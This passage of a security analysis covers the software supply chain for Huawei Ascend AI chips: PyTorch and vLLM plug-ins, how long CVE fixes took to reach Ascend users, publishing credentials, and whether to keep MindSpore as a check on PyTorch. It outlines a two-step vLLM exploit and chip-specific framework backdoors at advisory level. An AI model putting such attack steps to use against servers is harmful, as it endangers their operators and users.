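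The DeepSpeed error that discarded most of the gradients would probably also have affected Ascend users who chose to do part of each weight update in the computer's main memory. The mistake was in DeepSpeed's own code, above the layer that Huawei replaces. SGLang's flaws could not have affected this installation, because ms-swift doesn't support SGLang on Ascend.

Supply-chain attacks could also reach these machines. The guide suggests downloading packages from Alibaba's mirror of PyPI, which is faster in China. Because the mirror copies what PyPI publishes, it could pass on a malicious release, and might keep it for a while after PyPI had blocked the original. The guide's installation commands for vLLM and Megatron-LM specify an exact version, but nearly all of those for ms-swift and the side packages do not.

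The guide specifies PyTorch 2.7.1, but vLLM Ascend's *Versioning Policy* pairs this release of vllm-ascend with PyTorch 2.9.0. The *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide* for Twinkle, another ModelScope training tool, recommends the same combination and tells users to ignore any warnings about conflicts. Some Ascend users may therefore run combinations that the plug-in's developers don't list as compatible.

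### Chinese companies in the PyTorch Foundation

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation, which governs PyTorch, in October 2023. It appointed Fred Li, the head of its open-source computing team, to its seat on the foundation's governing board (PyTorch Foundation, 2023).

Three more Chinese companies joined the PyTorch Foundation in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon each got a seat on the board and another on the technical council, while the payments company Ant Group joined at a lower membership level. More than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the PyTorch Foundation's projects, which now include vLLM, DeepSpeed and Safetensors as well as PyTorch.

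The members include the makers of most Chinese AI chips. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites an estimate by market researcher IDC that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million accelerator cards in China in 2025. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000 and Cambricon 116,000, together 72 percent of the total. If all three companies make PyTorch the normal way to use their chips, a Chinese developer could switch between them without changing framework.

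Li says Huawei is working towards native support for Ascend, in which the PyTorch project itself would develop, release and distribute the Ascend version. Developers would then get the same PyTorch for any chip. Native support would probably bring fixes to Ascend users sooner, because they would no longer have to wait for updates to a separate plug-in. It would also make PyTorch's release system a better target for attackers, since anyone who took it over could insert malicious code into the Nvidia and Ascend versions together.

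Whoever published version 2.14.0 of Huawei's torch_npu plug-in on PyPI didn't use Trusted Publishing, which replaces stored passwords and tokens with credentials that expire within minutes. Huawei may therefore keep a permanent credential for publishing the plug-in, like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March 2026. A malicious release would reach many Ascend users but nobody who used only Nvidia chips.

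### How long Ascend users waited for fixes

A flaw in PyTorch or vLLM usually affects Ascend users as soon as it affects everyone else, but the fix can take months longer to reach them. Each version of the torch_npu plug-in works with one version of PyTorch, and each version of the vllm-ascend plug-in works with one version of vLLM, so a user who wants a repaired vLLM has to wait for a matching plug-in.

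The table compares when four flaws became public with vLLM Ascend's release dates. Release candidates are early versions for testing, while final releases are for normal use.

| Flaw | Public | First candidate with the fix | First final release with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's safe loading option, fixed in 2.6.0 | 18 April 2025 | 7 August 2025 (111 days) | 16 December 2025 (242 days) |
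| The same option again, fixed in 2.10.0 | January 2026 | 3 June 2026 (over 4 months) | 16 August 2026 (over 6 months) |
| vLLM's handling of images and video, fixed in 0.14.1 | 2 February 2026 | 27 February 2026 (25 days) | 30 April 2026 (87 days) |
| vLLM's loading of malicious models, fixed in 0.22.0 | 22 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 (8 days) | 16 August 2026 (55 days) |

According to GitLab's advisory database, the first flaw was in every version of PyTorch before 2.6.0. Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* confirms that it left vLLM open to attack on those versions. The fixed PyTorch was already available when the flaw became public, but vllm-ascend still published a final release on PyTorch 2.5.1 in September 2025. For the second flaw, torch_npu did not support the fixed PyTorch until 30 April 2026, and vllm-ascend took another month to produce a release candidate.

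The third flaw was the most dangerous for a public service because the attacker only had to send a request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a two-step attack. The attacker first sends an invalid image, and vLLM replies with an error message that contains a memory address. Operating systems put programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, but the leak cuts the number of possibilities from four billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*. The attacker then sends a link to a video that writes past the end of a buffer in the decoder that comes with OpenCV, the library where Xiao and colleagues had found most of their flaws in 2017.

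All of this normally happens on the server's ordinary processor, before any data reaches the accelerator, so Ascend chips would not have protected the server. Many Ascend servers have Arm processors instead of Intel's or AMD's, so an attacker would have had to adapt the last step for those servers. Only servers that accepted images or video were at risk. Still, vllm-ascend published a final release with the flawed code four days after the flaw became public, and both ModelScope guides recommend vLLM 0.14.0, the last version before the fix.

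The fourth flaw mattered less because attackers could exploit it only if the user ran Python in an optimised mode. According to NVD, vLLM's security check was an assert statement, which Python skips in that mode.

Using an older version of PyTorch protected Ascend users at least once, though this was luck and is less reliable than updating quickly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a flaw in vLLM that depended on a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, which had stopped checking certain arrays by default. The vllm-ascend releases for the affected versions of vLLM still used PyTorch 2.7.1. By the time vllm-ascend moved to PyTorch 2.8.0, vLLM had released a fix, though GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) says this fix only switched off the vulnerable feature by default.

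Large developers can avoid most of the wait for a fixed release by copying the fix into their own version of vLLM or by using another inference server, as DeepSeek does with DeepInfer. Smaller companies, universities and government offices that follow the standard instructions are probably the ones who run flawed versions for months.

### The security record of Huawei's own software

Few published flaws are in the parts of the stack that Huawei wrote. In 2024, MindSpore's security page listed eight, all from 2021 and all in MindSpore Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. OSV's *CVE-2023-2970* (2023) adds a memory error in the main framework, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3144* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3145* (2025) add two more. All three scored 3.3 or 3.5 out of 10 for severity. By comparison, the vulnerability listing *vllm-project* has 33 flaws in vLLM, which is about three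 years newer than MindSpore. Public advisories on CANN and the driver for Ascend servers appear to be even rarer.

MindSpore may really have fewer exploitable flaws, because a training framework mostly handles its owner's data, while an inference server takes requests from strangers. However, a lack of scrutiny probably explains more of the difference. One researcher, Wang Xuan of the security company Qihoo 360, reported all eight flaws on MindSpore's list. Outsiders who examined Huawei's other AI software have found problems. TASZK Security Labs' *CVE-2021-22390* and related advisories describe several serious errors in the driver for the AI processors in Huawei's phones. These don't show that the server driver has the same errors, but they are a reason not to be reassured by a short list of reported flaws.

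When two people search the same code independently, the overlap between their results gives a rough idea of how much remains. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same:

estimated total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If two researchers each find eight flaws and four are the same, they have found 12 of an estimated 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are easier to find than others, and both researchers tend to find the easy ones. Eckhardt and Lee gave the same reason for joint failures. With a single researcher there is no overlap to measure, so MindSpore's eight reports could cover most of its flaws or only a small part of them.

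Some flaws may also be known but unpublished. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and have restricted what researchers may publish before a fix is available. Nvidia's customers can at least read its regular security bulletins. Huawei does set repair deadlines for some of its code. MindStudio's *Vulnerability Handling Procedure*, which covers Ascend's development tools, allows 7 days for critical flaws and 14 for serious ones.

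CANN should receive more scrutiny now that its source code is public and AI models can search code easily. If so, the number of published flaws will probably rise, and the software may seem less safe for a while even as it improves.

A separate framework can still depend on software that PyTorch users also run. The same MindSpore page that lists eight flaws in MindSpore also lists 40 in other software it used, namely the Python language, the numerical library NumPy and the image library Pillow. PyTorch users commonly have all three installed. Pillow accounts for 29 of the 40 flaws and also produced the error message that leaked memory addresses from vLLM.

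### Whether to share PyTorch or keep an alternative

Sharing PyTorch brings in more reviewers. Ji'an Zhou and Li'shuo Song, who describe themselves in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* as security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw in PyTorch's safe loading option. PyTorch's fix protected American developers as well. If Alibaba had used only a Chinese framework, its engineers would have had much less reason to look for flaws in PyTorch.

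A common framework also makes it easier to check a new chip. CANN's *torchtitan-npu* adapts PyTorch's library for large training runs to Ascend, and has supported further training of DeepSeek's V4 models since April 2026. Its contributors test new features by comparing the loss on Ascend with that on a GPU. If the losses diverge, the cause is probably in Huawei's code or chip, because the rest of the setup is mostly the same.

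The project has already had to correct a mistake of this kind. When the code split a model's layers between groups of chips, it failed to divide the loss by the number of tokens, which made the gradient size in the logs far too large. The mistake resembles the wrong average in Hugging Face's code, but it was in the Ascend plug-in, so it didn't affect Nvidia users.

The same comparison can't detect a mistake or tampering in PyTorch itself, because either would affect both curves. Detecting them requires a second version of the model written in MindSpore, PaddlePaddle or JAX. To evade that check, an attacker would have to corrupt two projects with different maintainers and release systems.

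An American or Chinese agency that planted a backdoor in PyTorch could endanger its own country's models, which gives both governments a reason to protect PyTorch rather than tamper with it. This incentive is limited, though, because malicious code could check which chip it was running on and activate only on Ascend or only on Nvidia chips.

The old fear of losing access to PyTorch is also a fairly weak reason to leave it. PyTorch's licence lets anyone keep and change the code, so an American ban could cut Chinese companies off from the project's meetings and future work but not from the versions they already have. Chinese developers could then continue with their own copy, though it would still share every flaw PyTorch had at the time of the split.

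Chinese developers could get most of both benefits by training in PyTorch and keeping a second version of each important model in MindSpore. They would use the second version to repeat a small sample of the training steps. Coding models can now write much of this version, though it will be less independent if the same coding model writes both versions. The torchtitan-npu project includes set-up files for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which suggests some of its contributors use American coding tools. However, Claude Code can also run on other companies' models.

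MindSpore and PaddlePaddle can serve as a check only while enough people maintain them. As developers move to PyTorch, fewer remain to find flaws in the two frameworks and keep them working with new chips. Huawei pays for most of MindSpore's development but also wants its Ascend chips to work natively in PyTorch. If that succeeds, Huawei will have less commercial reason to keep funding MindSpore.
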